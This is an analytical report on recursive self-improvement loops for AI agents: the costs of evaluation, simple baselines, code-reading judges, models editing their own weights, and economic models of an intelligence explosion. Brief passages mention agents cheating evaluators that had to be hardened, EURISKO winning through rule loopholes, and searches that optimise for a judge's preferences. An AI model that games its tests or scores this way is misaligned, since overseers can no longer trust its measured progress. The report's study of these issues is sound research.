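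The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Red Queen system doesn't let agents set their own standard. It selects reviewers by testing them on a fixed set of labelled examples, so a reviewer that became more lenient would do worse on the test and be replaced. Under this arrangement, an agent can propose a new evaluator as long as it can't edit the test used to decide whether to adopt it.

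The labelled examples then set the ceiling. If the people who accepted or rejected those patches overlooked some kind of mistake, a reviewer that copies them will overlook it too. The search also reuses the examples to compare many reviewers, so the winner's curse applies to reviewers as well as agents. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both the coding agent and the reviewer use, so the two may miss the same mistakes. The labelled examples would reveal this only if they included such mistakes.

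The Cambridge team calls the work preliminary and says it will take longer searches to find out how far the method can go.

### Tasks that can support a long search

Gains usually get smaller as a search goes on, while each round adds more chances for a score to mislead. A test that is good enough for ten rounds may therefore be too weak for a thousand.

Scores are most reliable for mathematical constructions. A program can check whether 593 spheres touch a central one without overlapping, and the answer is the same every time. The arrangement itself is the goal, so its score doesn't have to predict performance on other tasks. AlphaEvolve can therefore test thousands of candidates on such problems without its scores becoming less reliable. But an exact check can still measure the wrong thing, as when EURISKO's fleets won through loopholes in the rules.

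The next case is making programs faster. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* says the company's three tasks suit automated research because they have clear measures, fairly little noise, and evaluators that can be hardened against cheating. But the hardening took continual work, and a new way to cheat can go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

Software repair is harder to score. Each task has tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee a good repair, and a few hundred tasks are a small sample of the bugs an agent might meet. Loops scored on these tests can find large improvements, such as a better editing tool, but may miss an edit that helps by one point. Writing that needs a judge is even harder to score. The four AI reviewers in the Red Queen experiment accepted between 5% and 86% of the papers by the same writing agent, so a search guided by any one of them would mostly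 optimise for that reviewer's preferences.

A compounding loop would need to select for skill at improving agents. This skill is also very hard to score, because each test result comes from an entire search, and search results vary by chance. A loop that selected its improvers on a handful of these results would be choosing largely by luck.

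## What the search costs and what simpler methods achieve

More reliable scores need more tests, and testing is already the largest cost in most of these searches. An improver writes each candidate once, but the candidate must attempt every task in the test set, and each attempt can take many model calls. A search with M candidates and N tasks requires M edits and M × N attempts.

Fu and colleagues report that in their search, SIFT, writing one new version of a coding agent cost about $0.12 and running it on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.00. Writing made up only about 2% of the cost of each version, so a better improver saves money mainly by needing fewer versions.

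### What self-editing runs have cost

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 2025 run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) repeated that search and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's with cheaper models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software jobs. The token counts are estimates.

| Search | Model | Attempts at tasks | Tokens | Time | Cost |
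|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 810 | 2.9 billion | 43 hours | $45 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Qwen-3.7-Plus | 820 | 2.5 billion | 48 hours | $125 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 800 | 2.1 billion | 16 hours | $30 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen-3.7-Plus | 800 | 1.8 billion | 20 hours | $90 |

The cost fell almost 500-fold, from $22,000 to $45, mostly because the models were cheaper. Even if all 41 working agents in the original run had attempted the full 200 tasks, they would have made only about ten times as many attempts as the DeepSeek run. The hours are harder to compare because the Huxley-Gödel Machine ran 20 processes in parallel, while the older system made one edit at a time.

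### The RSI Tax

These prices don't show whether a search was worth running, since a simpler method might have produced an equally good agent. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tested this in *The RSI Tax*, using tasks that arrived one after another, as they would in daily use. Only an agent's first attempt at each task counted towards its accuracy, and the methods could learn from a task only after that attempt. The "tax" is all the tokens a method uses to improve the agent, including those used on changes it rejects.

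Each of six methods ran on two sets of tasks, once with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and once with GPT-6 Luna. The first set had 15 tasks from each of seven software projects, and the agent lost everything it had learned at the end of each project. The second set was the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a fixed order.

The simplest learning method had the model keep a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which was added to the prompt for later tasks. After every four tasks, the model read excerpts from its recent failures and rewrote the note. The method did not test the note before the agent used it. In the table, accuracy is the average over the four combinations of model and task set. Tokens are totals in millions.

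| Method | What it changes | Accuracy | Tokens for tasks | Tokens for improvement | Share of improvement tokens spent on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 54.5% | 932 | 0 | – |
| ReasoningBank | A store of lessons | 53.6% | 947 | 49 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold code | 57.1% | 904 | 1,649 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | Written skills | 55.4% | 933 | 2,103 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | The scaffold, with restraints | 54.9% | 957 | 1,771 | 93.6% |
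| Note | One short note | 59.2% | 950 | 1.2 | 0% |

The note matched or beat Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in all four combinations. On average it used 65.6% fewer tokens in total than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill.

The accuracy differences are small. The agent with the note solved 225 of 388 tasks, compared with 217 with Meta-Harness and 207 with no learning. Each method ran only once per combination, so a repeat could easily reverse the order of the top two. The difference in tokens is far too large to be luck, so the safest reading is that the three searches used about three times as many tokens in total and gave no detectable advantage.

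Much of the testing achieved little. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, more than twice what it used on the 89 tasks. In one update, Meta-Harness used about 600,000 tokens to test a candidate it could not have accepted, because the current version already had a perfect score on the test tasks and the rule required a strictly better one. More than half of the tokens Meta-Harness used for improvement went to candidates that no later task used.

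Some of this waste comes from how Zhang and colleagues adapted the methods. EvoSkill normally tests on a fixed set of tasks, but here the set changed as new tasks arrived, so old versions had to be scored again. The test sets also held only two or four recent tasks, which makes it hard to tell a good candidate from a lucky one. A search designed for a larger test set may choose better with one than it did here. Token counts also don't translate directly into money. About 98% of the improvement tokens in Meta-Harness and EvoSkill were input, and providers often charge less for input that repeats earlier text.

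### When a search pays for itself

The task sequences were too short to show what a search is worth over long use. A search costs money once, but the agent it produces can save money on every later task. In the software projects, a change adopted after the twelfth task could only help with the remaining three, while a company might use the same agent for a million tasks.

Let F be the extra cost of the search, and c_old and c_new the cost per task without and with its result. If both agents solve equally many tasks, the search breaks even after

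n = F / (c_old − c_new)

tasks. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, the agent with the note used 2.41 million tokens per task and solved 70, and Meta-Harness's agent used 2.07 million and solved 69. Meta-Harness had spent 578 million more tokens on improvement. So

n = 578 / (2.41 − 2.07) = 1,700 tasks

or 19 times the length of the sequence. This assumes that the search then stops and the saving continues. The 2.07 million is also an average over every version used along the way, and the last version may be cheaper or more expensive to run. On the software projects with GPT-6 Luna, Meta-Harness would never break even at the observed rates, because the agent with the note used fewer tokens and solved one more task.

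When one agent solves more tasks, the fairer comparison is the cost per solved task. If the success rates are a_old and a_new, then

n = F / (c_old × a_new / a_old − c_new)

Suppose the search that took the invented agent from 40 solved tasks to 46 cost $600, and every attempt costs $1. The old version needs 46/40 = 1.15 attempts, on average, to solve as many tasks as the new one solves per attempt, so the search breaks even after 600 / (1.15 − 1) = 4,000 tasks. If the new version costs $1.10 per attempt because it checks its work more often, the break-even point rises to 12,000 tasks, and at $1.15 the search never recovers its cost.

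El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, calculated whether searches like ADAS recover their cost. On two of four question sets, the designed agents became cheaper per correct answer than hand-made ones after about 15,000 questions. On the other two they never did, partly because they cost more to run.

This calculation counts a failure only as a wasted attempt. If a programmer loses an afternoon to a bad repair, a higher success rate is worth much more, and the search recovers its cost sooner.

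### Asking again instead of searching

A search makes many attempts, so some of its gains may come from the number of attempts rather than from what it learned between them. El and colleagues checked this for ADAS, whose designing agent reads every earlier design. The agents it designed this way averaged 52.2 on held-out questions. When the designer saw only the seven starting designs each time, and so learned nothing from its own work, the average was 55.9. When it saw the best seven designs so far, the average was 55.2, so the growing archive seems to have distracted the designer.

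*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares program searches with two simple methods. Independent sampling asks a model for a program many times and keeps the best. Sampling with examples also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, whatever their scores. The comparison included ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling with examples did so on six.

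Both plain methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems with the same number of programs, and sampling with examples beat AIDE in six of ten Kaggle competitions with the same 24 hours. In designing scaffolds for competition mathematics, ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling all initially chose scaffolds that did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Their test sets were small, so the chosen scaffolds had scored well by luck.

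How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, every method reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The loops had no way to make this change, or the dataset switch that beat both rounds of autoresearch.

Each mathematical problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so a repeat could reverse some of those results. The plain sampling methods also have limits. In 11 dimensions, both placed 438 spheres around a central one and ShinkaEvolve placed 402, all far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints, but it's unclear how much each contributed.

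In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three models either five rounds of scaffold search or five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the models had no access to the tests, the average score was 68.2% with the starting scaffold, 67.4% with the scaffold found by search, and 72.3% when the model chose one of its five attempts.

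This comparison is a little unfair to the search, because making five attempts costs five times as much on every future task, while a better scaffold can be reused. But reuse can repay the cost of the search only if the scaffold does better on new tasks or makes them cheaper. When Wang and colleagues ran the search on 45 tasks, with access to their tests, and tried the resulting scaffold on 34 others, the average score on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after the search.

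Unfamiliar games gave the opposite result. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, the agent has to work out the rules by playing. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 2,000 actions per game, an agent that only revised its play scored 43.3, while one that could also rewrite its notes, tools and instructions during the game scored 77.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 21.1 and 38.2. The agents wrote tools such as one that finds what has changed between two screens. They were adapting to a single game, so the gains don't show that they had become better at the next one. Still, self-editing clearly beat revising play alone, even though the starting scaffold was already well engineered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the games, which were hard and unfamiliar and gave detailed feedback. On Terminal-Bench, a command line and a short prompt may already be nearly enough.

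### A judge that reads the code

Choosing tests more carefully can cut the cost of testing. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) first tests each edit on tasks related to the failures that prompted it, then on a few from other groups. SIFT keeps a fixed test but doesn't wait for the results. While a new agent is in the queue, a model compares its source code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents, one at a time, and picks the better of each pair. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, ten comparisons cost about $0.44, compared with $6.00 for the test.

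SIFT combines the verdicts in much the same way as chess ratings combine games. Each agent i has a strength θᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The search finds the agent strengths that best fit all the verdicts so far. It then chooses parents by their ranks on strength and test scores, penalizing agents it has already edited often.

On Polyglot with o3-mini, SIFT's search with the judge reached 35.1%, while a search without it reached 29.8%. With a small Qwen model, SIFT reached 31.1% in 224 processor-hours, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached about the same score, 30.5%, in 347. The SIFT run cost $34, including $4 for the judge. Most of SIFT's time saving came from editing and testing in parallel, which doesn't require a judge.

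The judge may be more valuable for avoiding agents that score well by luck. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the agent with the highest search score solved an average of 25.0 of 89 tasks in three full tests, fewer than the starting agent's 26.0. The judge's top choice averaged 32.7. The judge had read the code and found that the top scorer's main new feature was off by default, which no test score could reveal.

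These results come from single searches. The judge was also a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, so some of the improvement came from knowledge the agent didn't have. When the weaker GPT-5 was the judge in the Terminal-Bench search, the resulting agent still solved 34.5% of tasks, compared with 36.7% with the stronger judge and 29.2% before the search.

### Merging changes without scores

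ELITE, a system by Ren and colleagues, uses no task tests in its search. The model reads its own scaffold, lists seven specific weaknesses and writes a fix for each in a separate copy of the agent. Scripts check that each copy compiles, loads its tools and has changed only permitted files. The model then reads the copies that pass and writes one successor that combines the fixes it predicts will work together. If the successor passes stricter checks, it replaces the original agent.

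In one round, for example, one copy made the command-line tool report whether a command had failed, and another stopped the tool from hanging on very long output. Neither copy had the other's fix, but the successor had both.

Over ten rounds with DeepSeek, ELITE ran for 4.9 hours, used about 80 million tokens and cost $8. The table shows each system's average scores over three searches. The two Gödel machines took their test tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and no system used the other two benchmarks during its search.

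| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE gained almost as much on SWE-bench Pro as the systems that had tested candidates on those same tasks, and it gained more on the other benchmarks. Reading the code was apparently enough for the model to achieve most of what the Darwin Gödel Machine got from 810 attempts. The systems had different budgets and numbers of parallel workers, and the two transfer tests had only 50 tasks each, but the pattern was the same in all three searches.

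Without tests, ELITE scored lower than the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Pro with Qwen, at 45.6% against 50.0%. Another variant tested all seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks each round and kept the best instead of merging them. In its only run, it reached 91.7% on Pro, but 70.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot, so some of the gain from testing was specific to Pro.

The simple checks were essential. Without them, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro and scored well below the starting agent on the other two benchmarks. But code that runs without errors can still make an agent worse. In the DeepSeek search that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted successor raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four added only 5 points in total. Two of those four scored lower than their parents, but ELITE kept both because it had no scores that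 would have revealed the decline.

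## The limit set by the model, and loops that change the model

In ELITE's search, the later successors added far less than the first. Such slowdowns may happen because every version runs on the same base model, so a better scaffold can only make better use of the model's existing abilities. Zhang and colleagues call the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) "inherently limited" by its model for this reason. How soon a loop reaches that limit depends on how much a scaffold can add.

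### Changing one part and keeping the other

The clearest evidence comes from tests that change either the scaffold or the model and keep the other fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM's starting scaffold and its best SWE-bench scaffold with three models on the same 200 tasks. The search had used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Base model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
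| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

The evolved scaffold helped all three models, so the edits weren't useful only to Claude 3.5. But the largest gain was four times the smallest. The models scored within 4 points of one another with the starting scaffold and up to 26.5 points apart with the evolved one, so the crude starting tools had hidden most of the difference between them.

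This makes it impossible to say what share of an agent's ability comes from its scaffold. Going from Claude 3.5 in the old scaffold to Claude 3.7 in the new one raises the score by 39.5 points. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 30.0 points and the newer model then adds 9.5. If the model changes first, the newer model lowers the score by 1.0 and the new scaffold then adds 40.5. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the scaffold and the model each add more when the other is better.

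Srikanth and colleagues argue that a substantial share of an agent's ability depends on the scaffold. For example, with $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in the final AIDE² scaffold scored 1858 ± 22, while the far more expensive Claude Fable 5 in the starting scaffold scored 1796 ± 24. The lead is just under two standard errors, and it depends on the budget being in dollars, since $20 buys many more calls to Gemini than to Fable 5. At this budget, 48 of the starting scaffold's runs ended early because their history no longer fit in the model's input, so part of the gap comes from a fault that got worse in longer runs.

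Scaffolds still transfer between 2026 models, but there is less to gain. Yang and colleagues ran the SelfSearch agents built by GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSeek V4 Flash, where they solved 83.3% and 85.0% of 120 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 81.7% for the starting agent. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the starting agent solved 75.0%. Agents built by DeepSeek solved 79.2% and 76.7% there, slightly more than the 77.5% and 75.0% solved by agents from Sol, which belongs to the same model family as Luna. The differences amount to a few tasks, but there is no sign that a scaffold has to be built by the model that will use it. Running the starting agent on DeepSeek instead of Luna added 6.7 points, more than any of the scaffold changes did.

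With more reasoning and longer time limits than in the main tests, a SelfSearch agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1. That tied with OpenAI's Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison using the same model. The two scaffolds were developed independently, so both might be close to the most this model can do on these tasks, but a single tie is weak evidence for that.

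A scaffold can remain useful after scores level off by making each attempt cheaper. On SWE-bench Multilingual, one DeepSeek agent scored 5.0 points higher than the starting agent and spent 38.5% less on the tasks that both solved.

### 2026 models in a 2025 scaffold

The SelfSearch starting agent, adapted from the DGM's code, scored 75.0% and 81.7% with 2026 models, while the DGM finished its search at 50.0%. The gap suggests that newer models raised scores more than the DGM's whole search did, but the comparison is rough.

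The two agents attempted different tasks, and Yang and colleagues had changed the starting agent's routing and its execution loop, the code that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. In the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 scored 19.0%, no better than an older model, so something in the old code may have limited its score, and the new loop may have fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues also thought that SWE-bench was probably in the training data of many models, and its answers have had more time to get into the training data of newer ones. The starting agent that Ren and colleagues used, also with DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved only 64.0% of a different 50 Verified tasks. So the tasks, settings and scaffold can still change the score considerably.

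Even so, newer models probably explain most of the gap. The SelfSearch starting agent lacked two of the DGM's most useful discoveries, tools for replacing a passage and for viewing a range of lines. With Luna, it already solved three quarters of its tasks, and ten generations of self-editing added at most 2.5 points.

A scaffold loop can lose some of its advantage when a new model arrives, because some of its edits make up for weaknesses the new model doesn't have. The move to Claude 3.7 had the opposite effect, since the newer model gained more from the evolved scaffold than the older one did. Whoever runs the loop can't know in advance which will happen.

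### Why weights are harder to change

If the model sets the limit, the obvious next step is to let the loop change the model. Zhang and colleagues mention that an agent could rewrite its own training script, but they leave this for later because training a model takes so much computing.

Slow feedback is as much an obstacle as cost. Fu and colleagues could write and test a new scaffold for about six dollars. The company Recursive needed just under four months to build a small model from scratch, and at that pace the DGM's 80 rounds would take more than 26 years. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, is much faster but starts from what that model has already learned.

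Changes to weights are also more likely to do damage that nobody notices. A new file-editing tool affects only the steps that use it, and a programmer can read the code to see what it does. But a model uses the same weights for every subject, so a change that improves its mathematics might make it worse at translation, and a mathematics benchmark wouldn't reveal this. Restoring an old copy of the weights is easy, but someone has to notice the damage first. A loop that changes weights therefore needs a much broader evaluator than one that adds a tool, and broader tests cost more.

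Because of these costs, researchers tend to use small models, short training runs and limited updates. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes one such compromise, a system called SEAL. In SEAL, a model writes its own training examples and settings, and an ordinary training algorithm then uses them to adjust the weights. But SEAL discards the adjusted weights after each episode, so the improved model doesn't write the next set of examples.

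### The Eureka Machine and Flint

Recursive has gone furthest in applying automated research to a complete model. On October 21, 2026, it released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. *Introducing Flint* says the company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, helped develop "nearly every part" of the process, including the data, the training recipes and the software that runs the model.

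The search for Flint's design started from a model with 35 billion parameters (weights), of which 3 billion were active for each token. The model was a mixture of experts, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. The Eureka Machine tried different numbers and widths of experts and arrived at 40 billion parameters with 2.5 billion active. *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布* (杨, 2026) gives the final arrangement as 256 experts, of which each token uses six, plus one that is always active.

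After training, the Eureka Machine looked for ways to store the weights in fewer bits. Engineers usually keep a model's output layer at higher precision, but the system cut it to 4 bits. It then recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the compressed model to imitate the 16-bit original, which took nearly half as many steps as Recursive's usual method. The result scored within 0.7 points of the original. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this work shrank Flint by 71%. Going from 16 bits to 4 throughout would save 75%, so the system must have compressed nearly all the weights. It also wrote specialised code for Apple and Nvidia chips, which Nvidia says made Flint 55% faster on one of its machines.

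Recursive says that such contributions "compound", and they do multiply within a single product. If speed depended only on the number of active parameters, going from 3 billion to 2.5 billion would make the model 1.2 times as fast, and code that is 1.55 times as fast would bring the total speedup to 1.86 times. For gains to compound in the sense that matters for recursion, building Flint would have to make the Eureka Machine itself better at research.

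That step has not happened yet. Recursive calls Flint the starting point for "a research process that improves with each model it produces". Flint is unlikely to be the model that runs that process, since the company warns that Flint may need more guidance than larger closed models.

People also chose the direction of the search. The company decided to build a fast coding model for laptops, picked the target benchmarks, and tried to gain speed by reducing active parameters. It describes the builders as a "small team of people and agents". Measuring the Eureka Machine's contribution would require a comparison with a second team that had the same computers but used ordinary coding agents. The four-month figure is hard to interpret without that comparison.

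### A model that edits its own weights

Two projects from November 2026 avoid training by having a model write changes directly into its weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) call this self-rewriting in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session in which it could read and change a copy of its weights. It could run this copy up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect the copy's internal activity. The software blocked every method of training.

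One of the available tools weakens a particular signal inside the model. Let W be a matrix that writes one layer's output, and u a direction in the space of possible outputs, with length 1. The edit is

W_new = W − α × u uᵀ W

where α is the fraction to remove. If the layer would have written 6 along u and 2 along another direction at right angles to it, then α = 0.5 leaves 3 and 2. An edit therefore helps if u mostly carries something harmful.

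The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. At least part of the gain came from answers that no longer ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit. The edit seems to have corrected this kind of repetition more than it added mathematical knowledge. Unlike a prompt or a retry, it adds no computation to each answer.

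Fan and colleagues report that over eight consecutive sessions, the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". The model withdrew its edit in five of those sessions, so the rise comes from only three edits. The experiment shows that a change can persist, but it doesn't show recursion, because each session started again from the original weights. The edited model never wrote the next edit, and the three edits did not build on one another. Three unrelated edits would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

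Smaller models from the same family failed. The table shows the sessions in which the model alone decided whether to submit its edit.

| Model size | Code that ran without errors | Tests of its edits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 10% | 0 | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | 88% | 17 | Solved nothing after any tested edit; withdrew them all |
| 9 billion | 63% | 18 | Submitted an edit that cut accuracy from 47.5% to 0.0% |
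| 27 billion, first session | 75% | 5 | Withdrew a failing edit |
| 27 billion, second session | 88% | 15 | Raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% |

The 4-billion model's code ran as reliably as the largest model's did in its better session, so programming skill doesn't explain the difference. The 4- and 9-billion models changed weights at random and made poor use of their test results, while the largest model looked for a measurable difference first and dropped edits that failed. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, which is plausible, but the table has only one session for each smaller size.

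In a second experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with random numbers about 200 times as large as normal, which left the copy able to solve almost nothing. The model found and replaced the rows. Accuracy on text problems recovered from 0% to 33%, and Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) puts the recovery on image benchmarks at 7% to 70%. The recovery on images is good evidence that the repair was general, because the model had worked only with text problems. But an undamaged model did the repairing, and subtler faults would be a harder test, since a short script that ranks rows by size would probably find numbers this large.

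Zhang and Li's system, SelfWrite, does let the edited model write the next edit. In each generation, Qwen3.8-27B answers 500 new mathematics problems four times each and compares its internal activity on wrong and right answers. A typical edit weakens the average difference between the two:

d = (a_wrong − a_right) / |a_wrong − a_right|

Eight separate sessions each propose an edit. The system scores all eight on 500 hidden problems and merges the best into the weights if it improves on the current model.

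Over five generations, the gains on the hidden problems were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points. Selecting the edit with the highest measured gain inflates these figures, an effect called the winner's curse. If each comparison had a standard error of 0.8 points, the best of eight edits with no real effect would appear to gain about 1.1 points. A more reliable test used another 500 problems that played no part in the search. Accuracy on these rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

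The share of those problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts also rose, from 82.6% to 84.8%. A scaffold that picked the best of the original model's four answers to each problem could score at most 82.6%. Editing the weights raised that limit by 11 problems. The gain is small and a repeat might not reproduce it, but changing the model is supposed to bring this kind of gain.

The falling gains give no sign of compounding, though only a swap test could show whether the edited models were better editors.

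In both projects, people supplied the problems and the tools and set limits on the edits. Zhang and Li's prompt suggested comparing wrong and right answers, and their software capped the size of each change. Fan and colleagues' software protected the layers that handle the model's input and output. In the sessions that produced their best result, the software also tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

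### From small models to large ones

A loop that improves the training of large models can rarely test its ideas on them, because each test takes too much computing. Recursive's first automated experiments, in June 2026, were on small-model training and chip code. The changes that Karpathy's autoresearch found on a small model carried over to a larger one, but that model was only at the level of GPT-2. This result is encouraging for small increases in size, but it is little evidence about models that need thousands of times more computing.

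An improvement can shrink or reverse as models grow. Suppose C is the amount of computing as a multiple of the small test, and two training recipes leave these errors:

Old recipe: 1.00 × C^(−0.050)

New recipe: 0.97 × C^(−0.045)

In the small test, where C = 1, the new recipe's error is 3% lower, so a loop would keep that recipe. With ten times the computing, its error is only 1.9% lower. The recipes tie at about 440 times the computing, and at 10,000 times the new one's error is 1.6% higher. Testing at two sizes would have shown the lead shrinking, but the second test takes ten times as much computing as the first, and a projection from the two results may still be wrong. Recursive relied on a similar projection when it chose Flint's architecture.

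Some improvements avoid the problem because a loop can test them at full size. Timing chip code takes seconds, even when the code will run inside a huge model, and compressing a finished model doesn't require retraining it from scratch. This helps explain why AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to Gemini was a faster kernel, and why so much of what Recursive reports about Flint concerns speed and size. Changes to the training data or the learning algorithm might matter more, but their results in small tests are the least likely to hold at full size.

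Small tests can also lead researchers to reject ideas that would have worked. Self-rewriting failed on models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights, and failed completely at 9 billion. A researcher who saw those results would have had good reason to stop before trying 27 billion, where it worked.

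## When feedback would speed progress up, and what would slow it

Suppose a loop could improve models as well as scaffolds, and its discoveries still worked at full scale. Each discovery would help the AI find the next one, but it would also leave fewer easy discoveries to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger, and economists have a standard model for comparing the two.

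### The growth model

Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe innovation in whole economies. Its equation is

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is the level of software and dA/dt is how fast it rises. Software doubles when the same computers can do twice as much research, for example by running twice as many copies of an AI researcher. S is the research effort, and θ is a constant.

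The exponent λ sets how much progress speeds up when effort increases. Most versions of the model assume it is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, software improves by the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

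Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling A then doubles S too, so S = cA for some constant c, and the growth rate of software is

(dA/dt) / A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

This rises with A only if λ > β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with β = 1 and a first doubling time of one year.

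| λ (and r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times add up to no more than 7.7 years, however many doublings there are, so the equation predicts infinitely good software by then. Real software has limits, so r would have to fall at some point. With r at 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops.

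The same r can produce a much slower acceleration. A λ of 1.2 would mean doubling the effort more than doubles the pace, which is unlikely. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. The doubling time then halves only after 20 doublings, when software is a million times better.

### Estimates of r

In this model, r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of fields in which people did the research.

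The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that they estimated an r of about 0.32 for the US economy, and Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. At 0.32, doubling all the research done so far would raise productivity by only 25%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily.

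Software seems to give better returns. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests of proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it just over one standard error below 1. The median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem solver were above 1, but none significantly so, and each rests on a single average growth rate.

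In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) extend earlier work by Daniel Eth and Davidson, published by the research organisation Forethought. They start from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjust it for a future in which AI does the research and the stock of computers stays fixed.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
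| Better training makes AI researchers more capable, not just cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training also count | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware, where easy gains may remain | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which leaves about a 60% chance that r is above 1. Most of the steps are judgement calls. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without that adjustment, the calculation would give about 0.6.

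An r below 1 wouldn't rule out a burst of very fast progress. Davidson and Houlden imagine that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally good AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast. If r started at 0.7 and their other median values held, software would double about 13 times in the first year, compared with about four times a year recently, even though progress would slow throughout. Over their full range of values, they give a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they would fit at least ten years' worth.

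### The work that AI can't do

These calculations assume that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work instantaneous. The other 20 days remain, so the project goes at most five times as fast. In general, if AI does a share f of the work s times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

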